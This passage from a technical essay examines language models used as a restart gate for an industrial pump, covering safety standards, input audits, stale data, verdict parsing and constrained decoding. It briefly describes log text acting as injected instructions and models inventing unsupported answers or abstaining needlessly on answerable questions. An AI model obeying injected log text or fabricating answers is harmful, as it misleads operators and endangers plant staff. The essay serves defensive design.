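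That explanation comes from the final draft of TR 5469, which ISO/IEC published in January 2024. As a technical report, it offers information but sets no requirements that a plant can certify against. It sorts AI by how a system uses it and by how well existing safety methods apply to it. Flehmig and colleagues explain that usage level A1 covers AI that makes automated decisions inside a safety system, while level D covers AI that has no effect on the safety function because designers have separated the two and controlled the AI's behaviour. Existing methods fully cover class I technology, partly cover class II and do not cover class III.

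A language model with sole power to permit would be at level A1 and probably in class III, the hardest combination to justify. An advisory model could be at level D, where Flehmig and colleagues place their hydrogen system, and they argue that existing risk-reduction measures are sufficient at that level. Separate hardware does not guarantee level D. If the crew postpone maintenance on the shutdown system because the forecasts are good, the AI is affecting the safety function through the crew's decisions. TR 5469 defines level C for AI that is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, and a plant should rule out level C before claiming level D.

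The planned successor, TS 22440, is a technical specification that will contain requirements. Part 1 covers both AI within a safety function and conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the entry by the German standards body DIN. BSI, the British standards body, says the series applies to all types of AI unless it specifies otherwise, which would include language models. ISO/IEC closed comments on a committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, on 11 April 2026, and Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as under development in October.

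In December 2025, CISA and its partners warned against using language models for safety decisions. The warning appears under reliability in a list of AI risks, not in the chapter on failsafe mechanisms. The guidance is voluntary, so the warning is not binding. The agencies also recommend limiting AI's active control of plant without a human in the loop, and NSA (2025) repeats in its summary that humans should be involved in critical decisions.

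According to the failsafe chapter, operators should let AI systems "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations" and plan how to bypass or replace them. For the pump, avoiding disruption can conflict with failing closed, since keeping the pump isolated may disrupt production. Reverting to the existing interlock satisfies both aims if the interlock is adequate on its own. If it isn't, operators have to accept the disruption.

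In the EU, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It mentions that backup and fail-safe plans could provide robustness, and it does not prohibit language models in safety functions. High-risk systems include safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A gate on a waterworks pump could therefore fall under these rules while an identical one in a chemical plant might not.

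Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as the utilities above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

### Excluding the model or adding it as a layer

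Their error rate is one reason to keep language models out of safety functions. Another, which Feakins and colleagues point out, is that a company that buys a general-purpose model has almost no control over how its developer trained it. Safety engineers usually trace a component from its data and design through to its tests, but much of that record is unavailable for these models. Many of the safeguards that can be added are plain-text instructions to the same model whose behaviour is in doubt.

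*Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (Ludvigsen, 2025) makes a related argument about cybersecurity. It finds that replacing language models with symbolic AI (programs that follow explicit rules) would remove most of their weaknesses, and that in some situations people should not use language models at all. A limit switch on the relief valve is an even simpler replacement.

One argument for using a model is that rules and switches cover only what somebody thought to encode. A reader who knows the abbreviation can tell from a note such as "PSV off for recert, back tomorrow" that the relief valve is missing, but a program that reads only the permit register will miss it. Without the model, a tired person may have to read forty pages of logs at the start of a night shift, or nobody may read them. This is a good reason to let a model search the logs, but a weaker reason to let it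 permit a restart, because the plant could also require fitters to record a removed valve in a form that ordinary software can check.

The case for allowing models in safety-critical systems usually relies on a trustworthy monitor around them. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) applies this idea to cars with a monitor called FAME. The AI component may fail without warning, but the monitor should detect the failure and put the car in a safe state. Engineers then base the safety case on the monitor, which they can verify, so they do not have to prove that the AI is always right.

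In the pump case, a monitor with a reliable signal that the relief valve is missing can block the restart by itself, so the model adds nothing for that hazard. Without that signal, the monitor cannot detect that the model's GRANT is wrong. A monitor can therefore make it acceptable to have a model in the system, but it does not make the model's verdict good enough to replace a missing check.

Both sides could still accept a limited role for the model. The existing interlock must meet the plant's whole safety requirement without the model, and the plant claims no risk reduction from the model when it calculates whether the pump is safe enough. The model may only add refusals, for hazards that appear only in the logs. A manager could fairly object that the plant would then be paying for a component that contributes nothing to the official safety calculation and refuses 294 safe restarts a year.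 To find out whether the model is worthwhile, the plant can run it as an adviser for a year and count the unsafe requests that only the model catches.

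## Giving the gate the facts its decision depends on

Some verdicts are wrong because the text the model receives does not contain the fact that decides the answer. A better model or prompt can't correct these errors, so the designer has to find the missing fact and supply it.

### One command, two correct answers

Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman studied this problem in machines that accept typed commands (*The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, 2026). They cite a spray-coating machine whose settings a language model can change with no safety check between the model and the controller. Their own main example is the command "Set machine speed to 100 RPM", sent to a machine with a light curtain, which is a set of light beams that a person reaching in would interrupt. If the machine's other safety conditions hold, its rules allow the command while the curtain is clear and forbid it while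 something blocks a beam.

A judge who receives only the command can't be right in both cases. The wording is identical, so a judge who always gives the same answer to the same text either allows the command twice or denies it twice, and one of those answers is wrong. Guessing doesn't help on average. A judge who allows the command with probability q is right with probability q when the curtain is clear and 1 − q when it is blocked. The expected number of right answers out of two is therefore

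q + (1 − q) = 1

whatever the value of q. If the two guesses are independent, the chance that both are right is q(1 − q), which is never more than 25%.

This holds for a model of any size, and for a person. Adding the machine's rules to the prompt makes no difference, because the rules are the same in both cases. The judge could decline to answer, which means DEFER at the pump's gate, but if the gate defers every request, the operator has to decide them all.

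### What four models did with and without machine state

Taukoor and colleagues tested this on 50 cases, each combining a command with a machine state. The cases covered a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door, and in 33 of them the right answer was to deny the command. Thirty of the cases formed 15 pairs in which the same command should be allowed in one state and denied in the other. In 12 of these pairs, the two states differed in only one value. For example, the rules allow the mixing tank's inlet valve to open when the tank is 50% full but not when it is 96% full.

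Four small open-weight models judged each case from the command alone, then with the rules added, and then with the current machine values added too. Each model answered five times, and its most frequent answer counted. A pair scored only if both answers were right.

| Model | Pairs: command only | Pairs: with rules | Pairs: with rules and state | Raw accuracy with state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 96% |
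| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 86% |
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 68% |
| Always deny | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 66% |

Without state, the two prompts in each pair were identical, so no model reliably told the cases apart. The three isolated successes came from random variation in the models' answers between calls.

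Raw accuracy, the share of all cases answered correctly, can be high even when a gate solves no pairs. Always denying scores 66% only because 33 of the 50 cases were unsafe. Even with state, Llama 3.1 8B denied 94% of the cases and solved no pairs, yet its raw accuracy was higher than that of Mistral 7B, which solved four. On the assumed figures for the pump, by contrast, most requests are safe. A gate that granted every request would be right 98% of the time, slightly more often than the assumed model at 97%, but it would start the pump on all 200 unsafe requests and solve no pairs.

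The required reply format had no option to defer. When given the rules but not the state, Qwen gave no usable majority verdict in 37 of the 50 cases, and Llama gave none in 15. In some replies, the models mentioned the missing values and then assumed them. The researchers could not tell deliberate abstention from formatting failures and recommend that a working system let the model defer.

Two ready-made content filters, models that flag harmful text, were also tested. Llama-Guard 3 flagged none of 28 commands that depended on an interlock. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but also 26 of 49 commands labelled harmless. Neither filter received the machine's state, so they could only have made these decisions correctly by chance.

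The authors wrote most of the test themselves, including the rules for two of the three machines, and they ran no commands on real or simulated equipment. The state values were clean, complete and current, which is not guaranteed in a real plant. The models were also small and old by late 2026, and none was a frontier model. A stronger model might well solve all 15 pairs when it has the state, but without the state it would still face the same limit, because that limit follows from the proof, not the experiment.

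### Auditing the pump's inputs

Taukoor and colleagues' answerability audit checks whether the model's input contains enough information to determine the right answer. For the pump, the designer begins with the hazard analysis and lists every fact that could change the verdict. Each fact needs a source that the program can read and at least one pair of test cases that differ only in that fact.

| Deciding fact | Source for the program | Paired cases: safe, then unsafe |
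|---|---|---|
| The relief valve is in place | Position switch on the valve | Valve in place; valve missing |
| No open permit covers the pump or its pipework | Permit register, searched by equipment number | Permit closed; permit open |
| Nobody is still working under a lock | Cabinet that holds the lock keys | All keys returned; one key missing |
| The suction valve is open | Limit switch on the valve | Valve open; valve shut |

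The designer then compares the complete prompts for each pair. If they are identical, the model cannot tell the two cases apart, so there is no point in running it. Piper Alpha would have failed this test, because a prompt built from its logs would have been the same whether or not the relief valve was in place. Its operator would have had to fit a switch, require a signed inspection record, or send every such request to a person.

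If the prompts differ, the designer runs the model on both and counts the pair only if the model grants the safe request and refuses the unsafe one. Swapping the two sets of values tests whether the verdicts change with them. In the experiment, Mistral Small 24B correctly reversed both answers in 14 of 15 swapped pairs, but Llama 3.1 8B did so in only one.

A source must also be trustworthy. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating industrial advice from language models, rejects any recommendation that relies on unavailable, outdated or inconsistent evidence, however good it is otherwise. It separates trusted plant channels from retrieved documents, users' entries, stale values and the model's own assertions. Trust depends on where the evidence came from, not on how the text describes it. If an operator types "relief valve refitted and checked" into the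 restart request, the program should therefore label it as a claim and still read the switch. Text from logs can even act as an instruction to the model, a risk that *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) notes for retrieved content in general. A program cannot reliably detect such instructions before the call.

### Logs that do not fit

A model's context window limits how many tokens it can handle at once. If the logs and instructions exceed that limit, some services return an error, and others remove text and answer anyway. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that many services cut text from the beginning or middle of a prompt without signalling an error. *SHIELDA* (2025), a scheme for handling faults in model-based software, lists instructions and safety checks among the content that can be lost this way. The gate could lose the instruction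 to withhold when a permit is open and still return a well-formed GRANT.

Whether an over-long request fails or loses text depends on the supplier and the settings. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* explains that Claude models from 3.7 Sonnet onward return an error when the prompt and the reply together exceed the window. In a software library from OpenAI, over-long requests also fail by default, but the "auto" setting drops items from the beginning of the conversation. A forum post, *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, describes "auto" cutting text at about 75,000 tokens, far below the models' stated limits. This is one developer's report, but a plant can check it with a long test prompt.

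Cohere's *How Does Prompt Truncation Work?* describes an automatic mode that ranks pieces of the documents by relevance and drops the lowest-ranked ones until the rest fit in the prompt. This is risky for a question about restarting a pump, because a permit for "PSV recertification" may rank as irrelevant and be dropped.

A long shift log may not fit in the model's context window even when the model runs on the plant's own computer. Taukoor and colleagues ran their models with Ollama, which defaults to a window of about 4,000 tokens on machines with less than 24 GiB of video memory, according to its *Context length*. If a page of shift log takes 600 tokens, forty pages need 24,000, and the default window holds fewer than seven pages.

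A program can detect this fault before the call by counting the tokens in the complete prompt and adding room for the reply (which the limit can also cut short). It withholds permission if the total exceeds the limit. Automatic truncation should be off, so that a mistake in the count causes an error instead of a missing permit.

### Permits that the search misses

To save space, many systems send the model only the passages that a search program selects as relevant. A search for "pump A" can miss the permit for the pump's relief valve if the fitter filed that permit under the valve's number. Nothing in the prompt then shows that a permit is missing.

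Models are poor at noticing such gaps. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested eight ways of using a model to check clinical notes against transcripts of the consultations. They measured how well each distinguished a flawed note from the correct version, on a scale where guessing scores 0.50. The checkers scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. They ran without extended reasoning, so other settings might give better results. The pump's model has a harder task because it has no transcript to compare the logs with.

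Detection improved when the researchers listed the facts in the transcript and checked the note for each one. Their two methods still flagged only 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions, and wrongly flagged 3% and 6% of the correct notes. *AbsenceBench* (2025), a test of whether models notice deleted text, found that models did substantially better when a placeholder marked each gap.

The pump is an easier case than clinical notes because the designer already knows which facts the prompt must contain. Ordinary software can check for each of these facts before the call and withhold permission if one is missing. It should also distinguish "the register has no open permits" from "the register did not reply", since a carelessly written program returns an empty list in both cases. If the register holds seven open permits for that part of the plant and the prompt contains six, comparing the counts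 will show that one is missing. Counting cannot detect a permit that nobody filed, which is one reason the valve has a switch.

### Values that are out of date

A prompt can contain every fact the decision depends on, but some of those facts may be out of date. For instance, the program may read a copy of the permit register that updates only at midnight, or a pressure reading that stopped changing when a cable failed.

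The program can reject old values before the call by comparing their time stamps with a clock. Each fact needs its own maximum age, perhaps a few seconds for a pressure and a minute for a permit. The time stamp has to record when the instrument took the reading. If a network device stamps values when it forwards them, a reading that has not updated since morning will look new. A stuck sensor that keeps sending fresh time stamps also passes this check, so the program needs a second sensor or a known relationship between readings to detect it.

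### Changes between the check and the action

A check made before a call cannot detect changes that happen after the check. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) uses the term "stale authorization" for acting on a decision after the state that justified it has changed. In their example, a team has spent 9 of its 10 credits. Two one-credit requests both pass the check before either payment goes through, bringing the total to 11. Human review lengthens the time between the check and the call, and an approval can become invalid while the reviewer is still deciding.

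For the pump, the risk grows with the delay between reading the facts and starting the motor. If one of the deciding facts changes on average once in an eight-hour shift, a ten-minute delay gives about a 2% chance of a change, which would affect roughly 200 of the year's 10,000 requests. A five-second delay reduces that to about two requests. Most of these changes would be harmless, but the program can't determine from the old verdict whether a particular change is.

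Designers can shorten the delay between the check and the action by combining them into one step. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, did this for software agents running on GPT-4o, an older model, and cut the average delay from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. The facts can still change during the delay that remains.

The program can also repeat the check just before it acts. Shu tested this with 10,302 proposed software actions, artificially changing the circumstances of some after approval so that 4,403 were no longer valid. A system that checked only at approval carried out all 4,403. One that checked again at the moment of action, comparing both the action and the conditions behind its approval, blocked all the invalid actions and allowed all 5,899 valid ones. In attacks from an outside test suite, the same mechanism let through 25% of the invalid actions because some broke conditions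 it did not track.

The pump's second check therefore has to cover every fact on the audit list. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) describes a program that rechecked the user, the file and the permission before writing. It did not check whether the file had changed, so it overwrote newer work. The same error at the pump would be to confirm that the GRANT is genuine and names the right pump, but not read the relief-valve switch again.

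*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) ties each approval to one use and to the exact state it was based on. The pump's program can do the same by storing the model's verdict with the values it was based on, and discarding the verdict if any of those values differs at the second check. A change can still occur after that check, so the permit system should also refuse new permits for the pump until the pump has finished starting.

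That rule cannot stop a fitter who removes the valve without a permit, so the valve's position switch still needs to be in series with the pump's motor starter.

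## Turning a free-text reply into a permission

Even when the prompt contains every fact needed for the decision, the model still returns text, and the program has to check whether that text justifies a permission. The design of this check determines what happens when the reply is unexpected.

### Accepting a closed set of verdicts

The designer first defines a fixed list of valid verdicts. For the pump, these are GRANT, DEFER and WITHHOLD, and the program checks whether the model's verdict matches one of them exactly. GRANT lets the request go on to the remaining checks, and DEFER sends it to a person. The program treats anything else as WITHHOLD, even text that a person would read as approval.

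STORM, an open-source program that researches a topic and writes an article about it, has a gate with the opposite default. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*. STORM sends the user's topic to a model, with instructions to output "Yes." if the topic is appropriate and "No." with a numbered reason if it isn't. Once the model replies, the code rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No". The gate therefore fails open on unexpected text, and a lowercase "no" or a refusal to answer counts as approval. If the call to the model ends in an error, the gate fails closed and the code rejects the topic.

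Suppose the pump's program used STORM's test, with a prompt that asked for either GRANT or a "No" with a reason. The table shows how that test and an exact match on GRANT would each treat six possible replies.

| Reply | STORM's test | Exact match on GRANT |
|---|---|---|
| GRANT | Permit | Permit |
| No. The relief valve is missing. | Withhold | Withhold |
| no. The relief valve is missing. | Permit | Withhold |
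| I can't help with restarting machinery. | Permit | Withhold |
| GRANT once the relief valve is back. | Permit | Withhold |
| Nothing in the logs prevents a restart. | Withhold | Withhold |

STORM's test permits four restarts, although only the first reply is an unconditional approval. An empty reply would pass too. The test withholds permission for the last reply only because "Nothing" begins with "No". Exact matching also refuses that reply, which may be a false stop, but it permits a restart only when the reply is a clear approval.

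Exact matching also rejects "Grant." because of its lowercase letters and full stop. The program can safely ignore spaces and line breaks around the verdict, but looser matching is risky. For example, a program that accepts any reply containing GRANT would also accept "I would not GRANT this".

### Three strengths of constraint

The model's reply, GRANT, is only text, and the program should send the permission signal, never the model. Weng and colleagues distinguish three strengths of constraint by what it takes to break them. A designer could apply any of the three to the rule that the model must not start the pump's motor itself.

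A *prompt-only* constraint is an instruction to the model, such as "never send a start command". It fails whenever the model makes a mistake or follows contrary text in a log. With a *code-checked* constraint, the program inspects each command the model proposes and blocks any that would start the motor. This fails if the check has a bug, for example if it blocks START but misses RUN, which also starts the motor.

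A *capability-bound* constraint removes the means of breaking the rule. The model has no command, password or network connection that reaches the motor starter. According to Weng and colleagues, such a constraint does not fail, but that holds only while the capability is absent. Someone could restore it a year later by connecting a maintenance tool to the model, much as the old wire at Clapham restored a path around the new relay. In the 40 open-source systems that the researchers studied, only 25% of the constraints that needed to be capability-bound were.

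Code can check whether a verdict is one of three words, so the program should do this instead of relying on the prompt. An instruction to read every log entry carefully can only go in the prompt, so the designer should not claim it as a safeguard.

The program must also act on the result of its checks. In Skyvern, a program that operates web browsers, a policy check denied a click in every test run, but the code that carried out the clicks never read the decision.

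### Verdict last, then an end marker

Because a model writes its reply token by token, a verdict at the start cannot draw on reasoning that comes later. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, an older model, on hard mathematics problems. It solved 60% of them when it reasoned before answering, but only 10% when the software forced it to submit its answer through a function call (a structured message to another program), where it usually wrote no reasoning first. Reading shift logs is a different task, but it also takes several steps, such as linking a permit to a valve and the valve to the pump.

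Putting the verdict last also protects against replies that break off. Most breaks then fall in the reasoning and leave no verdict. One could still fall just after the first word of "GRANT once the relief valve is back", so the program should require an end marker as well. A valid reply might finish with this line:

`VERDICT K7MX42QP GRANT END`

The program accepts the reply only if this pattern appears once, on its own line, at the end. A reply cut off before END therefore grants no permission. If the reasoning mentions a possible verdict, the program finds either two verdicts or extra words on the line, and withholds permission.

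### One request, one state, a short life

The string K7MX42QP is a random code. The program generates a new one for each request, includes it in the prompt and requires the model to copy it into the verdict line. The code has eight characters from a set of 32, so a reply to another request has about a one in a trillion chance of containing the right code.

A matching code is good evidence that the reply belongs to this request. A mismatch exposes a stored reply from yesterday, or a reply about pump B that the software has mistaken for one about pump A. A match does not show that the verdict is correct, that the logs are complete or that the model used them, since copying eight characters requires no knowledge of the pump. It also does not prove who sent the reply, because anyone who can read the prompt can copy the code.

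After a valid GRANT, the program checks the other conditions and creates the permission. The permission carries the request number. Like the stored verdict, it is valid for one start of that pump, and only while the values it was based on stay the same. If one of them changes before the start, the operator has to make a new request.

The permission should also expire unless the program renews it. Suppose it lasts two seconds and the program renews it every half second while the motor is waiting to start. If the program crashes or the network fails, the permission lapses within two seconds. The program has to reread the switches and the permit register before each renewal. A separate timer that only repeated the signal could keep renewing the permission after the rest of the program had frozen. The model does not have to answer again, because ordinary software can tell whether a value has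 changed.

The designer must also decide whether the permission is needed only to start the motor or for as long as it runs. A continuous permission lets the program stop the pump if a value changes later, but every network failure longer than two seconds also trips the pump.

### How constrained decoding works

Strict matching causes false stops when the model approves a safe request in the wrong format. If this happens in 2% of the 9,506 approvals of safe requests, it adds about 190 false stops a year.

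Constrained decoding prevents most of these faults while the model is generating its reply. The designer writes a grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings are allowed. At each step, the software masks every token that would break the grammar, setting its probability to zero, and scales up the others so that they again add up to 1:

q(t) = p(t) / Z if the grammar allows token t, and q(t) = 0 if it does not

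Here p(t) is the model's probability for the token and Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use this method in their structured-output modes, according to *ExtractBench* (2026). Each supports only part of JSON Schema, a common language for describing data formats, but each should be able to handle a choice between three words.

*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that the guarantee does not cover whether generation finishes or whether the content is right, so the program still needs the end marker and the exact match. These checks also protect the gate if someone switches the grammar off or a software update breaks it.

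The grammar should allow any eight characters where the request-specific code goes, and the program should then check them against the right code. If the grammar contained the code, the mask would force it into every reply, so replies would pass the check even if the supplier's software had cut the code out of the prompt along with half the logs.

### When a mask hides confusion

Suppose a scanning fault has made the shift log illegible, and the model would most likely reply "The log is unreadable". The table shows assumed probabilities for the first token of its answer, before and after masking.

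| First token | No grammar | Grammar without DEFER | Grammar with DEFER |
|---|---|---|---|
| The (as in "The log is unreadable") | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| GRANT | 3% | 60% | 30% |
| WITHHOLD | 2% | 40% | 20% |
| DEFER | 5% | 0% | 50% |

Without a grammar to restrict the model's output, the program usually receives "The log is unreadable", finds no verdict and keeps the pump isolated. A grammar that allows only GRANT and WITHHOLD raises the chance of a GRANT from 3% to 60%, although the model has no new information about the pump. An unjustified GRANT also looks like a normal reply, so the program can't detect the fault as it could when the verdict was missing.

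DEFER must therefore be in the grammar, but on these figures including it only halves the chance of a GRANT. The mask redistributes the lost 90% in proportion to the probabilities the allowed tokens already had. DEFER gets no extra share for a blocked reply such as "The log is unreadable", even though the two mean much the same.

A mask can also remove the condition from an approval. Suppose the model is equally likely to begin its verdict with GRANT or WITHHOLD, and that after GRANT it stops 10% of the time and otherwise adds "once the relief valve is back". Without a mask, the chance of an unconditional GRANT is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. If the mask allows only the end marker after either word, that chance rises to 50%.

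If the system instead discarded malformed replies and tried again, GRANT would make up only 10% of the valid replies, because bare GRANT has a probability of 5% and bare WITHHOLD 45%. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves more generally that masking always produces allowed strings, but not necessarily with the probabilities that the model itself would give them.

### Whether models use DEFER

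*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested what models do when a form asks for something the input does not contain. One task showed a social-media post with counts of likes and replies, but no text from the replies, and asked how people had reacted. When answering in free text, GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in one of 40 trials. When the prompt specified a form with a required field for sentiment, it invented one in all 40. When the form also allowed "insufficient evidence", it invented none.

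Other models benefited less from that option. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still invented a reaction in 90% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 explained in prose why it could not fill in the required form. At the pump, such a reply would safely count as WITHHOLD, but an enforced grammar would have prevented the model from giving it.

Usman also enforced the form with a grammar on five open models, all with 14 billion parameters or fewer. In 203 trials, none used the option in any of the three fields that described the reaction. They used it 12 times in a fourth field, about controversy, so the software could produce it. These results come from one author's preprint about social-media posts and customer-support calls, and a gate's model might behave differently. A plant can test this by sending its own model illegible and incomplete logs and counting how often it returns DEFER.

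Models can also defer too often. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added "Unknown" as a third option to true-or-false logic questions that all had a definite answer. Three models then chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had a similar effect, so the presence of a third option caused much of the abstention.

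If the pump's model deferred on 34.5% of safe requests, staff would have to decide roughly 3,400 more requests a year, or nine a day. Some of that work would be worthwhile, because the answers the model would otherwise give are likely to be too unreliable for a gate to act on. When Ling and colleagues removed the option to abstain and repeated the questions the models had abstained on, only about 66% of the answers were right, compared with 50% for guessing.

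### Conflicting measurements of accuracy

Researchers disagree about whether structured output makes answers worse. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, compared asking small models for JSON, a common text format for data, with enforcing it through a grammar. On short reasoning tasks, enforcement raised the share of valid replies from 61.5% to 100%, but accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of replies that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

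The same study included a calendar task in which every reply had a valid format with or without enforcement. With enforcement, the share of correct entries still fell from 91.5% to 48.0%. A format check alone would have accepted the errors, nearly all of which were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) attributes most of the loss to the prompt. In six open-weight models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. Three recent closed models lost little or nothing when the prompt only asked for a format. With masking, one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, lost 59 points on mathematics in XML but gained slightly in JSON. A designer therefore has to test the exact combination of model, format and software that the gate will use.

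In the two studies that tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on mathematics, Lee and colleagues found a small gain with JSON, while Fan saw accuracy fall from 88.7% to 52.5%. Fan's long JSON layout had separate fields for each stage of the solution, and many replies hit the length limit before reaching the answer. The same layout did not affect Claude Sonnet 4.6. Letting Haiku reason freely before filling in the JSON recovered about 80% of the loss.

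Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, tested open models with the same prompt and format, changing only the masking. Masking matched or improved accuracy. They also prove that masking cannot make the correct answer less likely if the grammar allows that answer and the reasoning before it stays the same, because masking divides the answer's probability by numbers no greater than 1.

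This proof appears to conflict with Ray's calendar result, possibly because the proof treats the correct answer as a single string. The same calendar entry can be written in several ways, and a grammar may forbid the one the model would usually produce. Ray did not test this explanation.

The proof is less reassuring for a gate because it counts an unreadable reply as a wrong answer, whereas at the pump an unreadable reply is a safe failure. In the example of the illegible log, a grammar with DEFER improves accuracy by raising the chance of the right answer from 5% to 50%, but it also raises the chance of a GRANT from 3% to 30%.

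### Reasoning freely, constraining late

These studies mostly support letting the model reason without a grammar and applying the grammar only to the verdict line. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) does this in a single call by switching the grammar on when the model produces a trigger token. The trigger has to be a string that would not normally occur in the reasoning, or the grammar will cut the reasoning short.

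*Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) describes two ways this switch can go wrong. A model that uses up its token limit while still reasoning leaves an empty answer, which the pump's program treats as WITHHOLD. Some models may skip the reasoning and answer directly, so software waiting for the reasoning to end never applies the grammar. The exact match then has to catch any malformed verdict.

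Masking can also slow the reply. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) reports that responses to school mathematics problems took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long with masking as with a plain prompt. At that rate, a five-second reply would take 18 to 41 seconds, leaving more time for the plant to change before the motor starts. Applying the grammar to one short line should add much less delay.

A plant could also leave the grammar out and accept the false stops. Suppose the model is as confused as in the illegible-log example on 10 of the year's 200 unsafe requests. With a grammar that includes DEFER, those requests lead to about three wrong grants a year, compared with 0.3 under exact matching alone, but the grammar prevents up to 190 false stops. On these figures, the grammar is worth using only if a wrong grant does less than about 70 times as much harm as a false stop, which is unlikely for a pump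 with a missing relief valve. Tests showing that the model reliably chooses DEFER when the logs are unreadable would change this calculation.

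## Malformed, truncated, late and missing replies

The pump's program withholds permission after most bad replies because it requires an exact match on a verdict line. But this check covers only the text of the reply. Some calls return no text, and others return normal-looking text with a warning in the metadata. Careless error handling can also turn a failure into an approval before any check runs.

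### Nine faults at the pump's gate

For the first eight faults in the table, the program does not grant permission based on the faulty reply. The last column lists what should happen next.

| Fault | Typical cause | Visible sign | Check | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unparseable text | Model ignores the format | No valid verdict line | Exact match | One new attempt at most |
| Empty reply | Answer went to another field, or the model stopped at once | No text, often with normal metadata | Exact match | Correct the settings |
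| Reply cut at the length limit | Long reasoning or a low limit | No end marker; metadata reports the limit | End marker and stop reason | Raise the limit before a new attempt |
| Refusal | Supplier's safety filter, or the model itself, declines | Stop reason "refusal", or an apology | Stop reason and exact match | Send the request to a person |
| Contradictory verdicts | Confused reasoning | Two verdict lines | Count of verdict lines | Send the request to a person |
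| Time-out | Overload or network failure | No complete reply by the deadline | Program's own clock | Cancel the attempt's code |
| Duplicate or out-of-order reply | Network delay, retry or stored copy | Old or used code | Comparison with the current attempt's code | Discard the reply |
| Provider error | Outage, rate limit or wrong password | Error code instead of a reply | Status code | Wait, then make one new attempt |
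| Silent substitution of another model | Cheaper routing or an unannounced update | None in a single reply | Statistical test over many replies | Take the model out of the gate |

A program can always detect unparseable text, an empty reply, contradictory verdicts, a time-out or a provider error if it checks for them. Provider errors arrive with a status code in the 400s or 500s, which web services use for failed requests.

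### Warnings outside the text

A refusal or a truncated reply can look like a successful one. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, lists seven values for a field that gives the reason generation ended. When a safety filter refuses a request, the reply arrives with status code 200, which means success, and this field marks the refusal. The same field shows whether a reply hit the length limit or filled the context window. If replies have no end marker, a system can detect a truncated GRANT only by checking this field.

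The pump's gate should accept only the value `end_turn`, which means that the model finished naturally. One example in Anthropic's documentation handles five values separately and returns the text for any other, so it would treat a reply as complete if Anthropic added a new value. Another example asks the model to continue a truncated reply, joins the pieces, and after three attempts returns the joined text even if it is still incomplete. Both are reasonable for a chat program, where a person reads the result, but unsafe for a gate.

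Sometimes a reply has normal metadata but no text. Anthropic says that Claude occasionally returns an empty reply with the stop reason `end_turn`, typically after receiving tool results.

*CausalOdyssey* (Chen, 2026) describes a similar fault in a pipeline that suggests diagnoses for rare diseases. The pipeline runs the open-weight model Gemma 4 26B locally. Gemma can reason before it answers, and unless a request turned this feature off, the software put the reasoning in a `thinking` field and left the `response` field empty. Chen calls this a silent failure and now turns the feature off in every call.

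When `response` is empty, the pump's gate should not take a verdict from the `thinking` field, which might contain "if the valve is back, GRANT" as a step in the reasoning. It should fall back to WITHHOLD, because it has no second-best verdict to use. Chen's pipeline, by contrast, has a fallback that a doctor can still use. If the call that should rank diseases fails, the pipeline uses a ranking computed without the model.

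Many services can also stream a reply, sending it piece by piece as the model writes. Anthropic sends the stop reason only near the end of the stream, and its *handle streaming refusals* covers refusals that arrive after some of the text. A program should wait for the stop reason before acting on the verdict line, because otherwise it could start the pump on a reply that the supplier is about to withdraw.

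An empty stop reason should also block the permission. According to *stop reasons*, a page about Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, an empty value means the toolkit received no response from the service. This can happen after an early error or when the toolkit replays a stored result.

### A different model under the same name

A single reply can't reveal silent substitution, because the substitute model can produce a well-formed verdict line with the right code. The model name in the metadata doesn't help much, since it comes from the supplier that chose the model.

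Substitution can save a supplier money. *KBF* (2026) describes relays, companies that resell access to other firms' models. The relay decides which model answers each request, and the price gap between flagship and budget models gives it a reason to substitute. A supplier can also substitute only some of the time. Suppose 10% of the pump's requests go to a model that grants 5% of unsafe requests, while the model the plant tested grants 1%. With 200 unsafe requests a year, wrong grants rise from 2 to 2.8 a year (180 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.05).

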